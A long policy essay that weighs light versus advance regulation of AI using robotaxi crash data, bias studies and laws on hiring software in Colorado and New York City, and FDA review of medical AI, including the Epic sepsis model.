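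Tesla reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in roughly its first seven months in Austin, apparently over less than a million miles. That figure isn't comparable to Waymo's rate of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in the same city, because most of Tesla's reports involved minor damage and no injury. Tesla's record is also hard to interpret because an employee was present, and nobody outside the company knows how many crashes that person prevented. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo let the agency publish the descriptions it submitted. With so few miles and no descriptions, an outsider cannot tell whether Tesla's early service was safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

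Light rules in Texas brought the service to Austin sooner, and they have not led to a known disaster. But they leave local officials with little power when a problem appears. When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and the district had no permit it could suspend. Texas has since partly changed course with a 2025 law that requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless cars commercially and lets the state suspend or restrict them.

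### What waiting costs

The case for light rules rests heavily on the harm done by delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known estimate for cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

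A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. The lives saved in any year are roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of driving that self-driving cars do, times how much safer they are than human drivers. Suppose 40,000 people a year would otherwise die on American roads, and self-driving cars released now are 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer in year 11. They do 2% of all driving in the first year and gain two percentage points every year. Under the stricter policy, the cars arrive in year 11, already 90% safer, and spread at the same pace.

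In the first year, early release saves 40,000 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 80 lives. In year 11, the early cars do 22% of all driving and save 7,920 lives, while the late cars, in their first year, save 720. Over 30 years, early release saves 169,500 more lives. About 85% of that difference comes after year 10, when the cars are equally safe under both policies. The main benefit of early release in this model is therefore that it starts replacing human drivers sooner.

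The result depends on how fast the cars improve and spread. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saved by early release | Saved by waiting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 320,700 | 151,200 | Early release, by 169,500 |
| Without public use, the cars take 15 years to become 90% safer | 320,700 | 86,400 | Early release, by 234,300 |
| The late cars spread twice as fast | 320,700 | 302,400 | Early release, by 18,300 |
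| Cars released early never become more than 10% safer | 37,200 | 151,200 | Waiting, by 114,000 |

RAND's researchers expect cars to improve faster once they are on the road, which is the assumption in the second row. Uber's changes after Tempe and Waymo's software updates give this some support, since both followed problems on public roads. The third row matters because people may accept a nearly perfect car much more readily than one that drives slightly better than they do. The outcome in the last row is less likely, but it could happen if a company with cars already in service lost its reason to improve them.

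The calculation makes two more assumptions. The first is that someone knows the car is 10% safer. Crashes kill one or two people per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive billions of miles to show a 10% difference in deaths, and a regulator would have to judge from less serious crashes. The second is that a bad crash does not interrupt the spread of the cars. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise ended its driverless service across the country within a month.

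RAND's comparison is a strong argument against requiring near-perfect cars, which neither California nor Arizona has ever done. California's permits probably caused much shorter delays than such a rule would, though it is hard to say how short. When the NTSB finished its report in 2019, Waymo was the only company with a permit to test in California without an operator, and it had not yet begun to use the permit, so the rules were not the main thing holding Waymo back at that point.

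Waymo's crash figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a more realistic delay. Its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so a review that kept them from driving 20 million miles would lead to about 62 more injury crashes. That assumes each mile would replace a mile of human driving. But robotaxis drive empty between rides, and some of their passengers would otherwise take a bus. If a third of the miles replaced no human driving, the increase would be about 37 injury crashes.

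Even 37 injury crashes is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of a review, and a state should have a good reason to make a company with Waymo's record wait. But California could not have known that record when Waymo first applied, and the same review of Uber in 2017 would have delayed a car that could not recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. A delay also does more harm the more miles of driving it prevents, so a review does the least harm at the start, when a company has a few dozen cars and officials know least about how safe they are.

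## Hiring algorithms in Colorado and New York City

Bias in hiring software is harder to detect than a driverless car crash, which leaves a police report. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects usually gets a short email with no reason, so the bias can go on for years before anyone measures it. New York City and Colorado both wrote advance rules to expose such bias, but New York City's rules have produced few public audits, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect.

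### Do language models discriminate?

Researchers often measure discrimination by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the candidate's name. In the largest American experiment of this kind, three economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the rate of replies by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied much the same test to 14 language models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles, written for real job advertisements, and output a yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

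The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, close to the gap among human employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Changing the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer in only 1,396 of its pairs, about 6%, and it chose the White candidate in 953 of those. But in software that screens millions of people, a gap of two percentage points would affect tens of thousands of decisions.

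Another experiment found a bias against women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. The versions varied in pronouns, titles, memberships and descriptive words such as "decisive" or "empathetic", as well as names. In a check on 300 CVs where only the name, title and pronouns differed, the male versions still got higher estimates from three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

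Earlier results also conflict. Keita and colleagues cite a test on about 361,000 CVs in which a GPT model scored women higher and Black men lower. They cite another in which realistic prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The critics' claim that AI repeats the prejudice in its training data fits GPT-3.5-turbo well but many newer models badly. The direction of the bias depends on the model, the task and the prompt, so an employer can't infer it from research on another product. Someone has to test the product the employer uses, and retest it when the vendor changes the model.

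These experiments gave simple prompts to general-purpose models, and Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning in some of them. Evidence from real hiring is much rarer. The best comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics assessed applicants on online games rather than CVs, and trained models to compare their play with that of a client's current staff in the same role. Some positions shared a model.

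American regulators look for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule. They divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and may scrutinize a ratio below 0.8 if chance is unlikely to explain it. Across all its jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when the researchers checked each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

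Pooling can hide a disparity because gaps at different employers can offset each other. Suppose one employer's software recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. A second employer's software recommends 50 of 100 White applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. The pooled rates are 55% and 50%, a ratio of 0.91, which doesn't reveal the disparity at the first employer.

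Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, but disparities remained. The results don't prove that any employer broke the law, because an employer can defend a test with a disparate impact by showing that it measures what the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the games do that. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers expect their figures to understate the number of people affected.

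### Mobley v. Workday

American law already forbids job discrimination, so defenders of deregulation can argue that hiring software needs no separate rules. The main test of that argument is a suit that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed in 2023 against Workday rather than the companies that used its platform. He alleges that those companies rejected him for more than 100 positions, according to HRD's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

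Although Workday was not the employer, the court held in July 2024 that Mobley could proceed on the theory that it acted as its clients' agent (Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024)). In May 2025 the court let him invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed, including its argument that California's anti-discrimination law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere (Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). The American Bazaar reports that she kept a claim that the software screens out applicants for signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says the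 allegations are false.

These rulings help the defenders' case. Laws written decades ago can apply to a software vendor, and a judgment against one vendor could change screening at many companies at once. But three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Mobley was also unusually able to notice a pattern because he had applied for so many jobs through the same platform.

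The suit depends heavily on disparate impact, a legal theory that requires no proof of intent and so suits claims about software. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, to stop using the theory. The EEOC's guidance on applying it to hiring software has also disappeared. Private plaintiffs can still rely on disparate impact, but they must bring the cases themselves.

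Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view. If that view prevails, older applicants screened out by software may have to prove under federal law that the discrimination was intentional. Existing law is a good substitute for new rules only if it stays as broad as it was when people began to rely on it.

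### The Colorado law that never applied

Colorado's Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI, in May 2024. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important matters. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is hostile to the law but cites its main duties clause by clause:

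- Developers, and the companies using their systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This included disparate impact.
- Companies using the systems had to adopt a risk-management policy and write impact assessments.
- Developers had to disclose the risks to their customers and the public, and tell the attorney general when discrimination had occurred or was likely.
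- Each violation could bring a penalty of $20,000, and only the attorney general could enforce the law.

Employers would therefore have had to look for disparities before anyone sued over them. This might have exposed gaps like those in the pymetrics data, as long as the assessments examined each job separately.

Polis signed the law with "reservations". Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they wanted to revise it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 without changing the duties it imposes. Doubts about the law came from the Democrats who had to carry it out as well as from industry and Washington.

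Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law violated free speech, was too vague, and reached far beyond Colorado because it applied to any system that affected a Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. xAI has no office in the state.

The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, the first federal move against a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 order, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, argues that a company liable for disparities will monitor its results by race and sex and adjust the system until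 the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

The exemption was easier to challenge, because it let companies treat people differently by race for some purposes and not others. Colorado could have deleted it and kept the rest of the law. The argument about disparities is much broader, since federal employment law has its own disparate-impact test and would be open to the same objection. The newer models that favour Black names give some grounds for fearing overcorrection, but their developers produced that result without any Colorado law in force. An employer can also reduce a disparity without adjusting anyone's score by race, for example by dropping a game that doesn't predict job performance. No court has ruled on the department's argument.

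On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement, and on 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 Act. The 2024 Act never took effect, though some accounts say it did. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes its replacement as a lighter-touch regime.

| Matter | SB 24-205 (never applied) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
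| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | Dropped, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Developer's information for its customers | Yes | Yes, including known limitations and the kinds of training data |
| Notice to the applicant | Yes | Yes, with an explanation of the software's role within 30 days of a rejection |
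| Correction of wrong data and review by a person | Yes | Yes, with review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does more for individuals than for groups. A rejected applicant can find out which product the employer used and who made it, and can correct a wrong date or job title, but can't demand the correction of a score or prediction. The law also doesn't require anyone to compare results across groups, so disparate impact can still go unnoticed.

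The notices could still make lawsuits easier. Someone in Mobley's position would learn from each rejection whether the same vendor's software had played a part. The law also divides fault between the developer and the employer, and it voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else (Holland & Knight, 2026). Colorado has in effect moved from prevention towards liability, the approach defenders of deregulation generally prefer, and has made liability work somewhat better.

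State enforcement looks weak. The legislature funded 0.4 of a full-time post, at $46,190 for the year. The April court order also covers any replacement law. It bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file that request, and had not filed it by mid-November. Companies may therefore have duties that nobody can enforce for the first weeks or months of 2027.

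The law's cost is unknown. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado has published no estimate and asks for at least a year between the final rules and when the duties take effect. Weiser's office has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes that Colorado's law, unlike California's new rules on automated decisions, has no exemption for small organisations, so the objection that compliance falls hardest on small firms applies to it in full.

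### New York City's missing audits

Colorado provides no evidence on whether a duty to look for bias reduces it, because no company was ever under that duty. New York City has had one since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers that use an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates at least ten business days before using it on them. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

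Few employers have posted audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues report that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

An outsider can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Each may use no such software, may use software that the law does not cover, or may be violating the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. Under the city's narrow definition, the software's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and it need not report that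 decision to anyone.

Employers have good reasons to decide that way. An audit costs money, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for a plaintiff. Fines for violations start at $500, and applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to complain.

The distinction between assisting a recruiter and replacing one also matters less in practice than in theory. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI that favoured candidates of one race. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A score may therefore decide most cases even if it is officially only one of several factors.

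The city did little to check employers' decisions. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had most trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The agency has promised to adopt most of his recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

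Local Law 144 supports the defenders' claim that early rules often fail, but few employers follow it, so it can't have cost them much. It failed mostly because of its scope and enforcement. There have been too few audits to learn whether they reduce bias. Even a posted audit can mislead, because the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Pooling made the overall pymetrics figures look acceptable.

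Colorado's new law closes part of the gap by covering any output, including a ranking or a score, that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. California's rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, could repeat New York's problem because they cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a trained person with real authority analyse each result. That may be good practice, but outsiders will again find it hard to check whether employers do this. A simple remedy would be to require every large employer to declare which screening products it uses, whether or not it thinks the law covers them, or to require vendors to give regulators a list of customers.

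### When every employer uses the same screen

An audit of one employer's software also does not show the effects of many employers buying the same product. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and it is one way a group of institutions becomes brittle. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and most of the biggest federal agencies relied on a single screening service.

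Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and 100,000 qualified people apply to all ten. The number of people rejected by all ten depends on how many of the employers use the same product.

| Screening software | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant | People out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten products with independent errors | 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million | 0 |
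| One product at five employers, five separate products at the rest | 0.2⁶, or 0.0064% | 6 |
| Two products, each at five employers | 0.2², or 4% | 4,000 |
| One product at all ten | 20% | 20,000 |

The employers make 200,000 mistakes in total in every row, an average of two per applicant. An auditor who measured each employer's error rate would find no difference between the rows. But nearly everyone gets several fair chances when the employers use ten products, and one person in five gets none when they all use the same one.

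Employers may also lose when they share a hiring algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate on their lists. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate shared algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises the result as showing that firms may hire weaker staff when they all use the algorithm than when each uses its own, less accurate method. When the shared algorithm underrates a good candidate, every firm makes the same mistake, so none of them corrects it.

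Bommasani and colleagues used data from pymetrics to measure how often this happens. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Of those who applied for ten, the figure was 4%. If rejections had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their comparison and still found that rejection from every position was more common than chance would predict. Some employers shared the same model. Pymetrics also kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

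Some of that excess reflects real differences in ability, since a weak candidate would do badly with ten independent recruiters too, and the calculation from chance treats all applicants as equally strong. The researchers answer that in the experiment with 83,000 applications, being rejected by every employer was no more common than chance predicts. But the economists who ran that experiment designed their fictitious candidates to be equally appealing, so it could hardly have shown the effect of differences in ability. The data show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how many of them were rejected wrongly.

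The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Applicants would have to apply for about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. For most people, this vendor's software therefore meant a longer search rather than permanent exclusion, though a long search is hard on someone without savings.

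A further objection is that monoculture doesn't reduce the number of jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work under one algorithm or many, though they will probably be different people. Firms also move down the list once the top-ranked candidates have accepted offers. This is right about total employment, but it fits less well where software applies a fixed cut-off, as pymetrics usually did, because someone below the cut-off may stay rejected however many others have found jobs. It also matters how the rejections are distributed, because losing every chance to one vendor's mistake is much worse than losing one in five, which most people can absorb.

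None of the rules in Colorado or New York deals with this directly. Audits under Local Law 144 test for differences by race and sex, and SB 24-205 concerned discrimination against protected groups, but the people a shared model underrates may have no protected characteristic in common. Strict rules could even encourage monoculture if the price of audits drives out small vendors and employers all choose the product with the best compliance documents.

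The human review in SB 26-189 comes closest to a remedy, because the reviewer must look at the evidence and may not simply defer to the software. One employer's review can give another chance to a candidate whom the shared model has rejected everywhere. These reviews need not take much staff time. A typical pymetrics position drew about 2,400 applications and turned down about 1,000. If one in twenty of those rejected asked for a review, at 15 minutes each, the employer would spend about 13 hours on them. If everyone rejected asked, the reviews would take 250 hours, and the employer could well argue that this was not "commercially reasonable".

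Measuring the problem requires data from many employers, which only the vendors have. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to open hiring algorithms to independent researchers. Pymetrics gave them its data under an agreement that ended in December 2025, and neither Colorado nor New York City requires other vendors to share theirs with researchers.

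## Medical AI and the testing required before sale

No federal agency checks hiring software before employers use it, but companies have long needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of medical device. Medicine seems a good place to study what reviewing AI before sale achieves, although most AI devices reach the market without a new clinical trial and some widely used medical software has never been through FDA review.

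### How AI devices reach the market

Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that this route does not require prospective human testing, in which a company tries the device on new patients and records what happens. A company can often rely on laboratory tests or stored scans instead. Products with no similar product already on sale must take a slower route.

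The 510(k) route lets companies avoid repeating trials for every small variation on a familiar product. It suits AI less well, because two programs that detect the same disease in the same kind of scan may have been trained on data from very different patients. According to TechTarget, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025. Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that only 55.9% of 903 such devices had publicly available data on clinical performance when they were cleared.

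Other software needs no clearance because Congress decided in 2016 that it was not a medical device. The exclusions cover hospital administration, patient records, the storage and display of data, and products that encourage a healthy lifestyle without treating disease. Software that advises doctors is also excluded if it meets four conditions, which two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain:

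1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed how it applies these conditions. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options still fails the third condition. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, so small differences between products determine which ones benefit.

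| Software the FDA now intends to leave alone | Version it still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan itself |

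The FDA also relaxed its policy on wellness products. According to National Law Review, the agency will not focus on products that estimate blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen levels if they meet certain criteria. Some chatbots that people use for emotional support are sold as wellness products. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026)).

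The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say it was unusual for the agency to make such changes without asking for public comment. Another law firm's alert, Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, argues that the changes are not wholesale revisions. That seems right for software for scans and emergencies, which remains subject to review. But a company now decides, at least at first, whether its software gives the only appropriate answer, and the FDA may never see the evidence.

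### What the recall study found

Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and matched them to its recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Companies issued 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

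The researchers also compared devices by the clinical testing described in the FDA's summaries. They did not publish a simple recall rate for each group. Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for devices tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, they found that the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

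This association is worrying, but it doesn't show that validation prevents failure. The study did not adjust for the number of units in use, and a widely used device has more users to discover its faults. Recalls of unvalidated devices involved an average of 12,193 units, against 6,523 for validated devices, so the unvalidated ones may have been more widely used. Companies that run clinical studies may also engineer their devices more carefully. A recall can also be a good sign, because companies that look for faults are more likely to find them.

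A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence. It followed 903 devices, of which companies recalled 43. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. But the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the earlier study.

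Even if validation explained the whole difference in recalls that Lee and colleagues found, most validation studies would not prevent a recall. Suppose companies recall 3% of validated devices. If the odds of recall are 2.8 times as high without validation, they would recall about 8% of unvalidated devices, so they would have to validate about 20 more devices to avoid one recall. That would be well worth it for software that detects strokes, but much less so for software that measures harmless cysts. Devices tested on existing data averaged no more recalls than those tested in prospective trials, which is some reason to require the cheaper tests on existing data first.

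### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic's sepsis model apparently never had FDA clearance. In May 2026 the agency cleared a rival product, whose inventor, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, said no other cleared device monitors patients for sepsis before a clinician suspects it (epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026)). Epic's model does that kind of monitoring. The FDA's current guidance treats a sepsis alarm as a device, so the gap is partly one of enforcement. But when Epic released the model, the agency had published only a draft of its policy on such software, which it finalized in 2022.

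The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but patients developed sepsis in only 843 of them, or about seven false alarms for each correct one.

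Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model caught. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. Staff who get that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore the useful ones too.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The last point is fair, since an extra warning can save a life. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would have made the model miss even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The study also measured how well the model ranked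 patients, which does not depend on the threshold. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could appear to predict sepsis when it was only reflecting their suspicions. Researchers quoted by the University of Michigan (2024) found that the model did not seem to extract more from patient data than clinicians did.

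Epic released a new version in 2022. The company had started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the project, though it may have influenced the result. The new version uses a different statistical method and an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*; *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

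In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Right patient ranked higher | False alarms per true one | Median warning before clinicians acted |
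|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 6.7 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 2.8 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory, Georgia | 90% | 3.0 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 92% | 4.0 | 3.2 hours |

The old version ranked the right patient higher between 65% and 84% of the time in the same four systems, and produced roughly 6 to 13 false alarms for each true one. The update was therefore an improvement, though these figures count each visit only once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted every prediction separately and found about 24 false alarms for each true one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version reduces deaths.

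By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations had adopted the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one. No rule required them to switch, even though the new version was better and the old one had drawn four years of published criticism.

### Would FDA review have caught the problem?

A review before sale might well have missed the problem. Epic had built and tested its model on 405,000 patient visits and reported much better results than the Michigan researchers found, so it could have shown the FDA strong results. A rule requiring an independent test at several hospitals would have been more likely to reveal the problem. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 visits that examined why the model did better in some hospitals than in others.

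The most useful rule would probably require each hospital to test such a model on its own records before turning on the alerts, then publish the results. This can be done without a trial or any risk to patients, because the software can run without showing alerts while staff work as usual. The rule would burden small hospitals more than large ones, since few small hospitals employ people who can do the analysis, but the vendor could do most of it for them.

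Nobody knows how many patients the old model harmed. A patient it missed was often no worse off than in a hospital without it, unless staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that no central reporting is required when faulty AI leads to poor care. Without it, neither regulators nor defenders who think such cases are rare can count them.

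### What medical AI can do, and what delay costs

Good medical AI saves work and probably lives. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

Even Epic's old model did some good in a small randomised trial at MetroHealth, published in 2022. The emergency department sent the model's warnings about one group of patients to doctors and pharmacists. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A weak model can therefore help if a hospital organises its staff well to act on the warnings, which a review of the software alone would not show.

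CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of the rival product that the FDA cleared in 2026. The study covered more than 764,000 patient visits at five hospitals and found that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the product's alerts. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to help, so the true effect could be smaller.

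The FDA's review took up only part of the four years between that study and the clearance. The agency aims to decide a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions, and the whole process usually takes around five months. Dozens of hospitals were using the product before clearance. But clearance lets hospitals seek extra payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so a late decision can slow adoption even where it doesn't prevent use.

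At least 350,000 American adults with sepsis die in hospital each year. If a new tool were used in hospitals where a tenth of those deaths occur, and prevented 18% of the deaths there, it would save 6,300 lives a year. A five-month delay would then mean roughly 2,600 preventable deaths, or about 900 if the true effect were a third as large.

These are large numbers for one product, and they are the best argument against slow review. But they are right only if every one of those hospitals would install the tool on the day it became available. As with driverless cars, the loss depends heavily on how fast the product spreads, and hospitals took years to replace Epic's old model even though no regulator was delaying them. The tool must also work, because a five-month delay would do almost no harm if the model ranked patients little better than chance.

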